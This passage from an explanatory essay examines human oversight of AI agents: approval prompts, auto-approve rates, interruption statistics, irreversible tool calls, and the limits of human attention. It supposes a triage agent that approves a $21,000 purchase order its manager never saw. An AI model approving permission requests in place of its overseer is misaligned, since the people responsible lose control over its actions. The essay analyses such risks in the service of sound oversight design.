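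The reply to this argument is that asking also leaves decisions with people, especially when an agent stops for approval. If an agent asks before it exceeds the budget, the manager can refuse. Anthropic calls it an important kind of oversight when an agent stops itself, and recommends that developers train models to recognise their own uncertainty and raise problems with people.

But people can give up that veto in advance. Claude Code requires approval for each action by default, and users can turn this off. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. If the manager answers a single permission question by telling her agents that they may spend up to $25,000 on any order, they can also run longer unattended.

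Anthropic argues that experienced users are still supervising because they interrupt about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. The higher rate is evidence that some of them are watching, but it doesn't show that they catch the actions that matter most. They may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. If their turns are also longer, they may not interrupt any more often per hour of work.

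On Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build agents, people were less involved in more complex work. They were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

The company opposes rules that would make people approve every action. It expects such rules to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions might avoid most of that friction. Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, so people would be interrupted about once in 125 calls. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo, so the rate could be much higher for agents that place orders or send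 emails.

Even rare questions add up when one person has many agents. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the study that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for human input. That figure doesn't isolate clarification, because it presumably also includes time when an agent has finished its work and is waiting for the next instruction, or when its user is away.

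The study also estimated how long people would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein gives the figures as 12 hours for marketing and communications staff and 424 hours for engineers and researchers, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read all of it, but engineers can't stay in charge by checking everything, so they depend on the agents, or on other software, to pick out the few decisions that need a person. This is probably the best reason to think that better questions serve people, even when the same questions let the agents do more alone.

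Employees have responded by spending more time managing their agents. Work such as setting up and supervising agents grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Employees have also built tools for this, including an agent that sorts through other agents' requests.

Such an agent could save the purchasing manager a lot of time by answering factual questions from the files and sorting the rest by urgency. It could also weaken her control, for instance by approving the $21,000 order because she had always approved similar ones. Developers could prevent this by letting the agent answer factual questions and reorder the rest, but never approve or discard a request for permission.
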